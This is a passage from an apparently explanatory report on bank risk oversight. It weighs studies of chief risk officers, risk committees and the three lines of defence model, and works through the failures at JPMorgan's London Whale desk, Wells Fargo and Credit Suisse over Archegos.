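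In the main estimate, banks whose CRO reported to the board had stock returns 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks (a coefficient of 0.241). Banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive had returns 28 points lower (−0.278). On these estimates, a bank whose stock would otherwise have lost 26 percent would have lost about 2 percent if its CRO reported to the board and 54 percent if its CRO reported to the chief executive. Return on equity over 2007 and 2008 followed a similar pattern, at 9.5 points higher in the first group and 16.6 points lower in the second.

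Both results were statistically significant and held up under several changes in method, but they come from 13 banks. If one of the seven banks with a direct line to the board did 70 points better than expected for an unrelated reason, that would add 10 points to the group's average. The equation also has 16 explanatory variables for 85 banks, which leaves a lot of room for chance patterns.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt, because a change in one reporting line would have to explain a gap twice as large as the average bank's loss. More plausibly, banks whose risk officers reported directly to the board differed in other ways, perhaps because their directors took more interest in risk or their chief executives tolerated disagreement. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to correct for such hidden differences. But they measured governance before the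 crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines.

The separate coefficients for each reporting line also don't show how banks would have performed with both, as Regulation YY now requires.

Among the 85 banks, having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting a year was associated with returns 4.8 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet at least seven times a year to be associated with better returns than having no committee, and the average one met about four times. Frequent meetings may have helped, or banks that already took risk seriously may have called more of them.

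### More derivatives after a CRO arrives

By contrast, the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that banks that hired a CRO went on to hold more of the new, complex and untested derivatives that spread before the crisis. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. The sample contained 157 large American banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a blog post by a vendor of risk management software.

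Many banks created the CRO position to show regulators that they were controlling risk. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), which summarizes an earlier talk by Dobbin, links the appointments to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Dobbin argues that CROs advertised their ability to comply with the law while bringing their banks close to the limit of safe risk-taking. One would expect CROs to be too strict, because compliance professionals usually exaggerate the danger of punishment, which makes their own jobs more important.

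Dobbin and his coauthors offer two explanations. The first is the CROs' own training and goals. Many wanted to maximize risk-adjusted returns, the profit a bank earns for each unit of risk it takes, and a CRO with this goal may see a safety margin as a waste.

Suppose a bank limits its value at risk to $100 million but keeps it at $70 million in case its models are wrong. The CRO approves a derivative that, according to the models, reduces value at risk by $20 million. The trading desk then adds $50 million of new risk. If the amounts simply add up, the bank is now at its limit and earns more than before, without having broken a rule. But if the company that sold the derivative can't pay in a crisis, the bank's true exposure is $120 million, and it no longer has the $30 million margin that might have covered the error.

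Pernell described much the same thinking in a release by the American Sociological Association. She said CROs "rebranded themselves" and reduced banks' protective cushions, on the theory that "this margin for error didn't serve shareholders". They saw derivatives as a way to raise risk to the limit the rules allowed.

The other explanation is that managers in other departments may have stopped policing themselves once a senior officer was in charge of risk. In an account published by the University of Toronto, Pernell says the new position may have signaled to them that risk was already under control. The sociologists base this idea on research into moral licensing, the tendency of people to behave less carefully after doing something that makes them feel responsible.

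The relaxation effect would be a problem for the three lines model, which depends on the first line staying careful after a second line is added. It would also be hard to fix by making the CRO more independent, because a CRO with a protected job and a direct line to the board might reassure the trading desk even more.

An increase in total derivatives is consistent with both explanations, but they lead to different predictions that researchers could test. If CROs encouraged derivatives because they wanted higher returns, the growth should be concentrated in products they reviewed and approved, and it should depend on how the CROs were trained and paid. If other managers relaxed, standards should also slip in parts of the bank that the CRO rarely examined, even under a very cautious CRO.

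It is also consistent with a bank hiring a CRO to oversee derivatives trading that it already plans to expand. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, banks with above-median index scores held derivatives for trading with a face value of 1.84 times their assets, compared with 0.28 times at the other banks.

More derivatives don't always mean more risk, either. A bank can use them to protect itself against a rise in interest rates, for example, and a contract's face value is usually much larger than the amount the bank could lose. The sociologists had good reason to study derivatives, because new credit derivatives caused huge losses in the crisis. But results on derivatives can be fragile. Aebi and colleagues cite a 2011 draft in which Ellul and Yerramilli found less derivatives trading at banks with strong risk functions, but the link was not significant in the 2012 manuscript of the same paper.

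### Banks that had to appoint a CRO

The best way to deal with selection is to study banks that had no choice about having a risk committee or CRO. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) does this using the rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, which then required a listed bank holding company to have a board risk committee if it had at least $10 billion of assets, and also a CRO if it had at least $50 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper covers 94 companies from 2005 to 2015.

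The researchers compared companies that the rules forced to change with companies that already complied in 2010. Suppose daily stock volatility falls from 3 percent to 1.5 percent in the first group and from 3 percent to 1.8 percent in the second. Both groups benefit from calmer markets and the rest of the new law, so the second group's fall of 1.2 points estimates those effects. The first group's extra fall of 0.3 points would be the effect of the new committee or officer. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

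The researchers compared 14 companies that had to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one. Risk fell substantially in both groups after 2010, but they found no significant difference between the groups in volatility or tail risk.

They also compared companies just above and just below the $10 billion line. A bank with $11 billion of assets should be very similar to one with $9 billion, except that only the larger one needs a committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at the line. They found no significant drop among companies with between $3 billion and $17 billion of assets.

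The evidence on CROs is much thinner, because only four companies had to appoint one. The other 19 of the 23 companies that were above $50 billion in both 2010 and 2014 already had a CRO. Volatility at those four ended up 0.004 higher than the comparison predicts, a difference equal to 23 percent of the median company's volatility. Tail risk also appeared to rise, so the CRO requirement seemed to increase risk.

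There is good reason not to believe this result. The method assumes that risk would have followed the same path in both groups without the rule. But risk rose more during the crisis at the companies that already had a CRO, so it had further to fall afterward. The faster fall at those companies makes the four new appointments look harmful even if they had no effect. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the effect on volatility was no longer significant.

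They also could not compare companies on either side of the $50 billion line, because only two suitable companies were between $30 billion and $50 billion and only one was between $50 billion and $70 billion.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that neither the committee nor the CRO has a causal effect on risk. Their evidence gives some support to this for committees, although a sample of 14 companies could easily miss a reduction as small as Ellul and Yerramilli's 5.4 percent. For CROs, four companies are too few to show whether the rule worked, failed or did harm.

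They counted an executive as a CRO only if the title contained the word "risk", whereas Ellul and Yerramilli also accepted chief credit officers and others who oversaw risk for the whole firm. By that broader definition, every bank in the earlier sample had a CRO by 2008. Some of the four companies may therefore have already had someone doing the job, and for them the rule would mainly have changed a title.

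Another weakness is that the sample excludes all companies that failed or were taken over during the period. The researchers had to exclude them to follow the same companies before and after the law, but a risk officer's purpose is to prevent failure. A bank that failed in 2009 because of a weak risk function would be missing from the sample.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers measured about risk oversight | How they measured risk | Result |
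|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | The CRO's rank and pay, and the committee's experience and activity | Stock losses on the worst days | Lower risk with stronger oversight |
| Aebi and colleagues | Whether the CRO reported to the board or the chief executive | Stock returns and profits in the crisis | Better with a line to the board, worse with a line to the chief executive |
| Pernell and colleagues | Whether the bank had appointed a CRO | Holdings of new derivatives | More derivatives after an appointment |
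| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the law forced the bank to create a committee or appoint a CRO | Mainly stock volatility | No clear effect of committees; too few banks to judge CROs |

The studies that measured something close to power found benefits, while those that measured only whether a CRO or committee existed found no benefit or found harm. This fits the theory that some banks appoint risk officers to satisfy supervisors but give the officers no influence. It also fits the finding by Aebi and colleagues that committees were associated with better returns only if they met often. Balasubramanyan and colleagues mention a similar result from Hines and Peters, who studied financial firms that voluntarily created risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the committees were largely symbolic.

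If this explanation is right, a rule that only requires a bank to have a CRO will achieve little, and the provisions on dismissal, pay and access to the board matter more. But none of the four studies tested those provisions directly. High pay and a senior title are signs that a bank values its risk officer, and a regulator who orders a reluctant bank to provide them may not make the officer more influential.

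The same pattern could appear because cautious banks choose strong risk officers. The studies of power are the most exposed to this problem, because banks chose how much to pay their CROs and whom the CROs reported to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues reduced the problem by studying a legal requirement, but they measured only whether the officer or committee existed. No study yet combines a measure of real power with a change that banks did not choose.

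Balasubramanyan and colleagues also looked at derivatives, which allows a partial check on the sociologists' claim. Companies that had to appoint a CRO did not significantly increase their derivatives for trading. But this result again comes from only four companies. Supervisors also watched derivatives much more closely after 2010 than in the years Pernell and colleagues studied, so a relaxation effect in 2004 might not have appeared in 2014.

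Some banks may also have raised their risk after appointing a CRO while others reduced it, so the average effect could be zero even if there were real effects at individual banks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that a bank that measures its risks better might discover that it had been too cautious. A rise in risk would not be a failure of risk management if it stayed within the bank's risk appetite.

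### Losses that stock prices don't show

Three of the four studies rely heavily on stock prices, which leave out losses to depositors, taxpayers and other banks. If investors expect the government to rescue a large bank because its failure would endanger the public, that danger may even make the bank's stock less volatile.

A stock price also doesn't reflect a risk that investors haven't noticed. The position described earlier earns $10 million in most years and loses $300 million in one year out of 20. In a good year, it would have no effect on the stock's worst days unless investors knew about it. An average over the worst 12 or 13 days of the year mostly measures ordinary bad days, while the losses that ruin banks may come once in decades. The results from 2007 and 2008, when hidden risks came to light, are therefore more informative than those from calm years, even though they cover a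 single crisis.

Aebi and colleagues found some evidence that what is good for shareholders in normal times can be dangerous in a crisis. Among their 372 banks, those with more independent directors and more directors from finance had worse returns in the crisis. They think these boards had pushed managers to take risks that investors wanted at the time. A CRO who reports to such a board is independent of the chief executive but answers to directors who want her to approve more risk. The researchers also expect that a strong CRO could reduce a bank's returns in good years, which would give shareholders a reason to weaken her before the next crisis.

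Supervisors have better measures. They can see how often trading desks exceed their limits, how often executives raise a limit after a breach, and how often the CRO objects and is overruled. Researchers could use these records to see whether a risk officer changes decisions, without waiting for a crisis. But the records are confidential, so outsiders can't use them unless supervisors publish anonymized data.

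The OCC's proposal to exempt most large banks from its heightened standards could make such data especially useful. If the OCC adopts it, many of the exempted banks will still have a CRO but will no longer need their board's approval to dismiss her. Comparing how often executives overrule her before and after the change would come closer to testing independence itself than any of the four studies did. Researchers would have to rely mainly on changes within the exempted banks, because the eight banks still covered are all much larger and would be a poor comparison group.

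## Interviews and surveys: how the three lines work in practice

Researchers have to talk to traders and risk staff, or work alongside them, to learn what traders tell the risk staff and what the risk staff leave out when they write to the board. Annual reports and stock prices don't show this. Zhivitskaya (2015) talked to these people and worked alongside them for a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*.

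She worked for eight weeks in the risk division of a major investment bank in 2012, and nine weeks in the risk function of a global insurer in 2013. She conducted 67 interviews according to her methods chapter (61 according to her abstract) and recorded 60 of them. Of the recorded interviews, 24 were at the bank and similar firms, 21 were at the insurer and similar firms, and 15 were mostly with non-executive directors. Seven people in the last group chaired a board risk committee.

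Most of the people she recorded were risk staff, auditors or directors, so the thesis contains little about how traders see the system. She treated their answers as evidence of how they understood their jobs, and she says her sample is too small to judge what works. The thesis is still useful evidence on how information and disagreements move through a firm.

### What changed inside two firms

Before the crisis, the investment bank's CRO reported only to the head of a business, much as Lehman's risk function did. By 2012 he reported to the chief executive and to the board risk committee, which the bank also had to consult about his pay. Zhivitskaya writes that the bank had started to discuss a deal's risks first, instead of judging it only on expected returns. But the chief executive also chaired the board, so the CRO's reporting line to the board was less independent than it looked.

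At a global firm she observed, the risk committee overruled a business that wanted to grow. The firm sold policies with a guarantee linked to the stock market. Local managers and their own risk managers thought the return justified the risk. The committee considered hedging the guarantees but decided that an adequate hedge would cost too much, so it recommended limits on sales. The board approved the limits, and local managers had to report to the CRO on whether they were keeping to them.

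This is how the three lines are supposed to work, and it shows that a committee can restrain a business before it has lost money. But regulators had already expressed concern about the firm's exposure to stocks, and the committee might have been less strict without that pressure.

### Why adoption figures don't show that the model works

Most large organizations say they use the model. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 percent of whom said their organization followed the IIA's version. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 percent said they had implemented the model, including 96 percent of those at financial institutions.

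The 75 percent figure excludes respondents unfamiliar with the model. If they made up a fifth of everyone surveyed, and none of their organizations used the model, the true share would be 60 percent. Both surveys also rely on auditors, whose professional body publishes the model.

Banks that answer "yes" can also mean different things by it, and a bank can honestly say yes even if many of its first-line employees have never heard of the three lines. Zhivitskaya compared diagrams of the three lines from the four largest accounting firms. PwC placed human resources in the first line and KPMG placed it in the second. KPMG also counted outside auditors in the third. Mabwe, Ring and Webb (2017) found that UK financial institutions lacked a common understanding of the lines. The first-line employees Zhivitskaya spoke to never called themselves "the first line", and many did not know what the phrase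 meant, though everyone in the second and third lines used it.

Widespread adoption makes it harder to tell whether the model works. If 96 percent of banks have three lines, almost all banks will have them, whether they fail or survive. Schuett treats the model's popularity as weak evidence in its favor, though he adds that organizations may be sticking with what they already have. In banking, an even simpler explanation is that supervisors asked for it. Using the model also doesn't mean being happy with it. In a survey described in Risk Library's *Operational failures of regulatory risk management*, 66 percent of risk and compliance practitioners wanted it updated.

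Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. He quotes Power, Ashby and Palermo (2013), who studied risk culture in financial firms, as writing that the model's effectiveness is "not based on any clear evidence". Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call the model "untested". Howard Davies, a former head of the FSA, had helped Zhivitskaya find people to interview, so neither was an outsider hostile to bank regulation.

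The closest thing to a test covers only the third line. Schuett describes a survey by Carcello and colleagues (2020) of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. It compared audited business units with unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk.

Comparing units within one company removes many differences between companies. But auditors usually pick the units that look riskiest, and some of those would have improved anyway. The survey also measured what managers believed, and managers who have just spent weeks answering auditors' questions may want to think the audit was worthwhile.

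Schuett also mentions a study of the 500 largest Danish companies, which linked closer adherence to first- and second-line practices with better financial performance. This result is weak evidence about safety, because a company with hidden tail risk also performs well until the loss occurs.

### What reaches the risk staff and the board

A senior risk manager at the insurer told Zhivitskaya that the model is sure to fail if the first line "keeps its files and mouths closed". He thought this could happen if the head of a business had much more power than his counterpart in the risk function, if the business was too busy to answer questions, or if risk managers failed to notice that they were seeing only what the business chose to show them. Auditors have less trouble getting information, because their charter gives them a right of access something like a search warrant.

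More information is lost on its way to the board. At the bank, senior people decided which figures to pass upward, and junior analysts carried out the process without having to think much about it. At the insurer, a team of five, including its most junior members, discussed which risks to raise. The head of risk and then the CRO could add or delete items before the team wrote the board's papers. The insurer's method gave staff a better chance of drawing attention to a risk while it was still small, but if the CRO deleted that risk, the directors would probably never know about it.

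None of the directors said anyone had withheld information from them, though they might not have known if someone had. They complained more about having too much information. One described being "deluged" with thousands of pages. Some admitted asking for more detail than they needed because regulators might otherwise accuse them of neglect. A common remedy was to read summary figures regularly and ask for a detailed report on one topic at a time.

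Accurate figures can mislead a board too. Zhivitskaya describes an investment bank that hired a law firm to investigate its large losses on subprime securities. The directors had seen the bank's exposure only after subtracting its hedges, which covered only modest falls in price. Suppose a bank owns $10 billion of mortgage securities and has hedges that pay for the first 10 percent of any fall. It might report a net exposure close to zero, yet it would lose $3 billion if prices fell by 40 percent.

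Directors have few ways to discover such a problem. An outside auditor checks the bank's accounts, but no outside auditor checks the reports that go to the risk committee. Directors also told Zhivitskaya that they lacked data comparing their bank with others. If a bank's bad loans are growing much faster than its competitors', it may be lending carelessly, but its directors may see only their own bank's figures.

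### Blurred responsibility and weak challenge

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards condemned HBOS's board in April 2013 and criticized the three lines model itself that June. In passages that Zhivitskaya quotes, it said the model had "lent undeserved credibility to some chaotic systems" and created a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that banks had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front line.

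Three sets of checks could produce less care than one. Traders may leave caution to the risk staff, who may assume that the traders understand their own positions, and both may expect the auditors to catch whatever they miss. One risk committee chair told Zhivitskaya that his problem with the model began when it took responsibility for risk away from the business. The sociologists who studied derivatives similarly suggested that managers relax once a bank has a CRO. But neither they nor the Commission measured whether people became less careful because other lines existed.

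Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, trace past failures to four weaknesses:

- **Incentives in the first line.** Banks asked traders and their managers to control risk but paid them mainly for meeting financial targets.
- **Independence in the second line.** Risk functions formally report to the board but deal with senior managers every day, and over time they may adopt the views of the people they oversee.
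- **Expertise in the second line.** Risk staff may not be able to challenge a complex model or value an asset that rarely trades. Traders still tend to be more senior and better paid, which makes it hard to recruit good people to oversee them.
- **Judgment in the third line.** Auditors decide each year which parts of the bank are riskiest. If they choose badly, they spend their time in the wrong places.

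Their example of poor expertise is Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, who kept unauthorized positions for more than a year. The back office and risk control departments noticed irregularities and questioned him several times, but accepted his false answers. They knew enough to ask, so this may have been a failure of persistence as much as of knowledge. At UBS, the auditors examined the critical mortgage desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but took months to finish their report. The delay was serious, but it is a poor example of auditors choosing the wrong target.

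Pay also makes it harder for the second line to be independent. In one firm that Zhivitskaya observed, first- and second-line bonuses depended partly on the company's results, while auditors' bonuses depended only on their own performance. A new group CRO moved risk staff onto the auditors' system so that nobody would lose money by exposing a problem. A senior risk manager objected that he improved the company's returns by challenging bad proposals, so he should share in those returns. His argument is reasonable if bad proposals lose money quickly, but less so if they make money for years first.

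### Cost and box-ticking

One interviewee told Zhivitskaya that a bank that put a risk officer next to every employee and checked each transaction from start to finish would be fairly safe, but also expensive to run and probably not a very nice place to work. Directors worried that too much attention to process would distract them from the few big strategic questions that could ruin the firm.

Practitioners make similar complaints. In Risk.net's *Three lines of defence model comes under attack*, operational risk managers call the model too formalized. Rhizome's *Who’s on first, what’s on second, who’s covering third?* describes risk staff who are supposed to challenge decisions but end up as devil's advocates whose advice the business plays down. In that case, the bank pays for a second line whose objections are recorded in the minutes but don't change the decision.

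### "The banks applied it badly"

Defenders of the model blame banks for implementing it poorly. Oliver Wyman's *Whose Line Is It Anyway?* (2015) argues that firms got poor results because they adopted it half-heartedly. Oliver Wyman is a consulting firm that advises banks on such matters, so it benefits if they decide they need to try harder. Proponents quoted in *The three lines of defence* say the model can prevent serious misconduct such as unauthorized trading if banks implement it properly and heed its warnings.

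The second of those conditions is a major limitation. If the model works only where executives already listen to their risk officers, it offers little protection against executives who overrule them, as Antoncic's superiors did at Lehman when she raised the alarm.

If defenders of the model blame every failure on how a bank applied it, no failure can count against the model itself. *Supervising with a learning mindset*, published by ECB Banking Supervision in May 2026, observed that failures often reveal control functions with too little independence, a lack of challenge and blurred responsibilities. A defender can take these findings to mean that the banks lacked a real three lines model, while a critic can take them to show what the model usually looks like in practice.

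The claim can be tested if someone defines what it means to apply the model well before the losses occur. Suppose a supervisor grades 40 banks on whether risk staff can see the trading desks' positions directly, how often executives overrule the risk staff, and whether the board is told when that happens. She rates 20 banks strong and 20 weak. If two of the strong banks and eight of the weak ones suffer severe losses in the next downturn, the model's defenders have some support. If five in each group do, the defenders should stop blaming poor application. Even the first result would not settle the matter, because cautious banks might both earn better grades and lose less for other reasons.

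Ellul and Yerramilli's index comes closest to such a grade, because nobody could revise a bank's score after it lost money. But it left out the first line and internal audit, so it did not measure how well all three lines worked together.

Even a fair test of well-run systems would not show how hard they are to run. That difficulty matters, just as doctors would hesitate to prescribe a drug that works only when taken every two hours, because most patients won't take it that often. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), a review by an industry standards body, reports that years of effort have not always changed how people in the three lines behave, and that the model has at times appeared badly designed, badly implemented or both. However, a senior risk manager at a large US bank told Risk.net that the industry was about 80 percent of the way to a mature model, up from 30 percent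 three or four years earlier. If he is right, time may solve part of the problem, but his figures describe how complete the structure is, not whether it has reduced risk.

Some of the complaints also concern the design of the model, and better application would only partly answer them.

| Complaint | What a careful bank could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who is responsible | Write down each person's duties | Each group can still rely on the others to be careful |
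| The first line controls the information | Give risk staff direct access to trading systems | Traders still know more about what they plan to do next |
| Risk staff lack expertise | Pay them more and hire experienced traders | Trading may still pay better in good years |
| Risk staff lack independence | Have the board approve the CRO's pay and dismissal | The CRO and the heads of the businesses still work for the same chief executive |

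Zhivitskaya emphasizes the last of these problems. She thinks the units may be less independent than they look, because they all ultimately report to the chief executive even though they also report to board committees.

### Whether there is a better alternative

Defenders can also ask what a bank should use instead. Davies and Zhivitskaya, as quoted by Schuett, call the three lines "the most carefully articulated risk management system that has so far been developed". One risk committee chair told Zhivitskaya that the model was "probably the least worst" option.

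This is a good argument against scrapping the model, because banks would still need someone independent to measure their risks and someone else to check the measurements. It is much weaker as evidence that the current arrangement works, because supervisors have given banks little reason to develop another. Critics can also propose changes to one part of the model and ask banks to try them, without having to design a complete replacement.

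Arndorfer and Minto suggest such a change to pay, in which a bank would keep bonuses small relative to salaries and give none to a trader who missed a control objective. Smaller bonuses would directly reduce the temptation that can defeat a risk officer's veto in Landier and colleagues' model. The control objective would help less if a trader could meet it while taking a risk that nobody had measured.

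### A fourth line outside the bank

Arndorfer and Minto's main proposal is to treat supervisors and outside auditors as a fourth line of defense. Both groups would stay outside the bank but have a defined role in its control system. Internal auditors, outside auditors and supervisors would regularly exchange information, under rules about what each may see and what must stay confidential. For example, internal auditors might tell a supervisor that a desk often overvalues its own bonds. An outside auditor who heard this could then test those valuations more thoroughly.

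This would bring in people whose jobs the chief executive does not control, and it would give directors some of the outside checks they lack. Arndorfer and Minto acknowledge that poor communication could create new gaps, and that people who have to disclose more may change what they do in harmful ways.

Outsiders also have to act on what they learn. The SEC found out that Lehman was over its risk limit and failed to act. Supervisors can make mistakes too, which is one reason the ECB has given its banking supervisors a second line to review their work. Outside auditors depend on the bank for their fees.

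A fourth line could also blur responsibility further by giving the other three one more group to rely on. Schuett cites Davies and Zhivitskaya's objection that extra lines would overcomplicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators want structural change. American regulators have since intervened less and relied more on banks' internal auditors. Arndorfer and Minto also wanted closer cooperation with internal auditors, but as part of stronger outside oversight.

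### Risk staff on the trading floor

Other banks have tried to bring the second line closer to the first by putting risk specialists inside business units, where they can object while a trade is still an idea. Bankers sometimes call this the "1.5 line". *Risk management overhauls juggle speed and independence* reports that some banks find this faster, but that supervisors are divided over it. GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, had a "1.2 line", according to Risk.net's *Three lines of defence*.

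The investment bank where Zhivitskaya worked split its risk division between managers who sat with the traders and a separate central unit. A senior risk executive there said that rejecting a trade was usually the result of a long discussion rather than a simple refusal. An outsider counting vetoes would therefore underestimate the risk staff's influence, and might also miss a risk manager who had stopped objecting because he had come to think like a trader.

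The central unit was supposed to guard against this. Its staff kept their distance from the desks but were expected to spend some time on the trading floor every week. Most of those Zhivitskaya interviewed said they didn't always have time to go. This would have left them more dependent on their colleagues on the floor to know what the traders were doing, and less able to tell if those colleagues had become too close to the traders.

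## Case reports: bank failures and scandals after the reforms

JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank all had risk staff, board committees and internal auditors when they ran into trouble between 2012 and 2023. Inquiries into each bank later established who knew about the danger and when. Lehman's executives had overruled a risk officer who objected, but senior risk officers at these four banks more often went along with the business.

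### JPMorgan Chase and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2012 its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. Their positions were so large that competitors nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

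In the first three months of 2012, the traders increased the portfolio's net face value from $51 billion to $157 billion. In mid-January, its value at risk exceeded the investment office's limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for four days. JPMorgan temporarily raised the limits. At the end of January, the office switched to a new model that cut its reported value at risk in half, although the traders had not reduced their positions. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model, even though the office ran part of the calculation by hand on spreadsheets.

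Other measures still pointed to trouble. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, but its risk staff tended to treat a breach as a sign that the limit or the measure needed fixing. In late February one measure put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, very close to what the bank eventually lost, but the office's senior market risk officer thought the measure was producing garbage. The office had only just appointed a chief risk officer of its own.

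The other checks came late. On March 30, a week after the head of the office had ordered the traders to stop, internal auditors criticized how the office verified the traders' valuations. The OCC received reports showing some of the breaches but didn't follow them up.

JPMorgan should have stopped the trade in January. The portfolio had lost about $100 million by the end of that month. If the bank had made the traders get back under the old limit before it changed the model, they could not have tripled their positions.

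### Wells Fargo's false accounts

The misconduct at Wells Fargo harmed customers first. Under pressure to meet sales targets, thousands of employees opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' authorization, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank agreed in 2016 to pay $185 million to settle regulators' investigations. To prepare Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), its independent directors then had a law firm conduct 100 interviews and search more than 35 million documents.

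The warnings went back more than a decade. In 2004 the bank's internal investigators expected 680 cases of employees cheating to meet sales goals that year, up from 63 in 2000. They suggested reducing or dropping the goals. The Los Angeles Times described the pressure on branch staff in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015.

That same month, managers told the board's risk committee of 230 dismissals. The bank fired 5,300 employees for such practices over five years. The directors said they had not known the total until regulators announced the penalty in September 2016, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

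The first line was the Community Bank, Wells Fargo's branch network, which set the sales goals and treated each case of misconduct as the act of one dishonest employee. According to the directors' findings, quoted in HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*, its head, Carrie Tolstedt, "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information" and tried to stop colleagues from escalating investigations. Wells Fargo had decentralized its second line, so each business had its own risk officers, and the bank's CRO had little authority over them. The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, worked alongside the executives whose pay program she was supposed to question.

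Someone outside the Community Bank could have provided a working check, without modeling rare losses, by adding up the dismissals each year and asking why honest employees found the goals so hard to meet. The 2004 memo came close to such a check.

The directors had an interest in showing that managers had withheld information from them. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that their report mostly ignored the board's part in the scandal. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against 12 of the 15 directors. The false figure of 230 supports the directors' account, but by then they could also have learned about the problem from a newspaper.

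The OCC brought cases against individual executives, including people in the risk and audit functions. In January 2025, it published a decision that Russ Anderson had failed to credibly challenge the incentive pay program from 2013 to 2016 (OCC 2025). It ordered her to pay $10 million and barred her from banking. In a second decision, it ordered the former chief auditor, David Julian, and an audit director, Paul McLinko, to pay $8.5 million between them.

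All three appealed, and very little of the money was paid. In April 2025 the OCC settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000, and issued personal cease-and-desist orders to both. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that the agency agreed that October to settle with Russ Anderson for nothing. The agency also dropped its attempt to ban her from the industry, according to *OCC Drops $10M Fine, Ban In Wells Fargo Ex-Exec Deal* (Hill, 2025), though a spokesperson told Banking Dive that the OCC had restricted her work in banking and that all its actions had been warranted.

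The heads of the business lost much more. The board took back another $28 million from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $47 million from Tolstedt, bringing its total pay penalties above $180 million, according to Wells Fargo. That order of blame seems right, but a risk officer deciding whether to confront a powerful colleague now has less reason to fear the consequences of staying quiet.

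### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, whose earlier hedge fund had settled insider trading allegations and pleaded guilty to wire fraud. When Archegos defaulted in March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The bank's board appointed a committee of four directors and hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate the loss. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents and other records. It gives the most detailed account of how all three lines of defense can see a danger and fail to remove it.

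Archegos bet on stocks through swaps. The bank paid Archegos any gain on a stock, and Archegos paid the bank for any fall. Archegos also gave the bank collateral, called margin, at the start. If Archegos stopped paying, the bank would lose whatever the margin didn't cover.

Credit Suisse fixed this margin in dollars for the life of the swap. Suppose Archegos put up $7.5 million on a $100 million position and the stock then doubled. Archegos could withdraw its $100 million gain, leaving the bank with $7.5 million of margin on a $200 million position. If the stock then fell 4 percent and Archegos couldn't cover the loss, the margin would be used up. The bank's ordinary stock loans to Archegos had "dynamic" margins, which rose with the size and riskiness of the portfolio.

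In 2019 Archegos asked for lower swap margins and said a competing bank offered them. Credit Suisse cut the standard margin rate from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent. The cut was defensible at the time because Archegos's swaps were mostly bets against stocks and offset the stocks it owned. The bank also kept the right to cancel the swaps on any day or to demand more margin. By the end of February 2020 the offset had disappeared, but the bank did not restore the old margins.

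The credit risk staff had set a $20 million limit on "potential exposure" to Archegos, meaning the estimated loss if Archegos defaulted, excluding the worst 5 percent of cases. They had also set a $250 million limit on the estimated loss in a stress scenario. At the old margins, Archegos's swaps had never breached the potential exposure limit.

| Date | Warning | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
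| April 2020 | Potential exposure is more than ten times its limit. | The business says it is comfortable with the margins. |
| July 2020 | The loss in a severe crash would be $828 million, more than three times the limit. | The business and risk staff discuss a new margin system, then let the idea drop. |
| September 2020 | Archegos is still at nearly twice the limit under a milder scenario, called "Bad Week", that the business had asked for. | A new oversight committee asks for an update at some future meeting. |
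| January–February 2021 | Risk staff cut Archegos's credit rating to the bottom third of hedge fund clients. | They raise its limits to $50 million and $500 million. |
| February 2021 | Risk staff want another $1 billion of margin. | The bank accepts $500 million, mostly money that it already held. |
| March 8, 2021 | Archegos has $20 billion of swap positions. The next-largest client has $5 billion. | The committee decides to ask for $250 million if talks on dynamic margins make no progress. |
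| March 11–19, 2021 | Archegos ignores the proposal for dynamic margins and asks for its trading gains. | The bank pays it $2.4 billion. |

The first line had its own risk unit, a version of the "1.5 line" that other banks have tried. When the unit's head died unexpectedly in February 2020, the business replaced him with a sales executive who had looked after Archegos for years and remained its main contact. In February 2021, engineers told him that the dynamic rules for Archegos's stock loans would require $3 billion more margin if the bank applied them to the swaps. He asked for less strict rules instead, which would have required about $1.3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that the business told the second line about the $3 billion figure. Neither of the two executives who ran the business above him believed that he himself was responsible for swaps in the United States.

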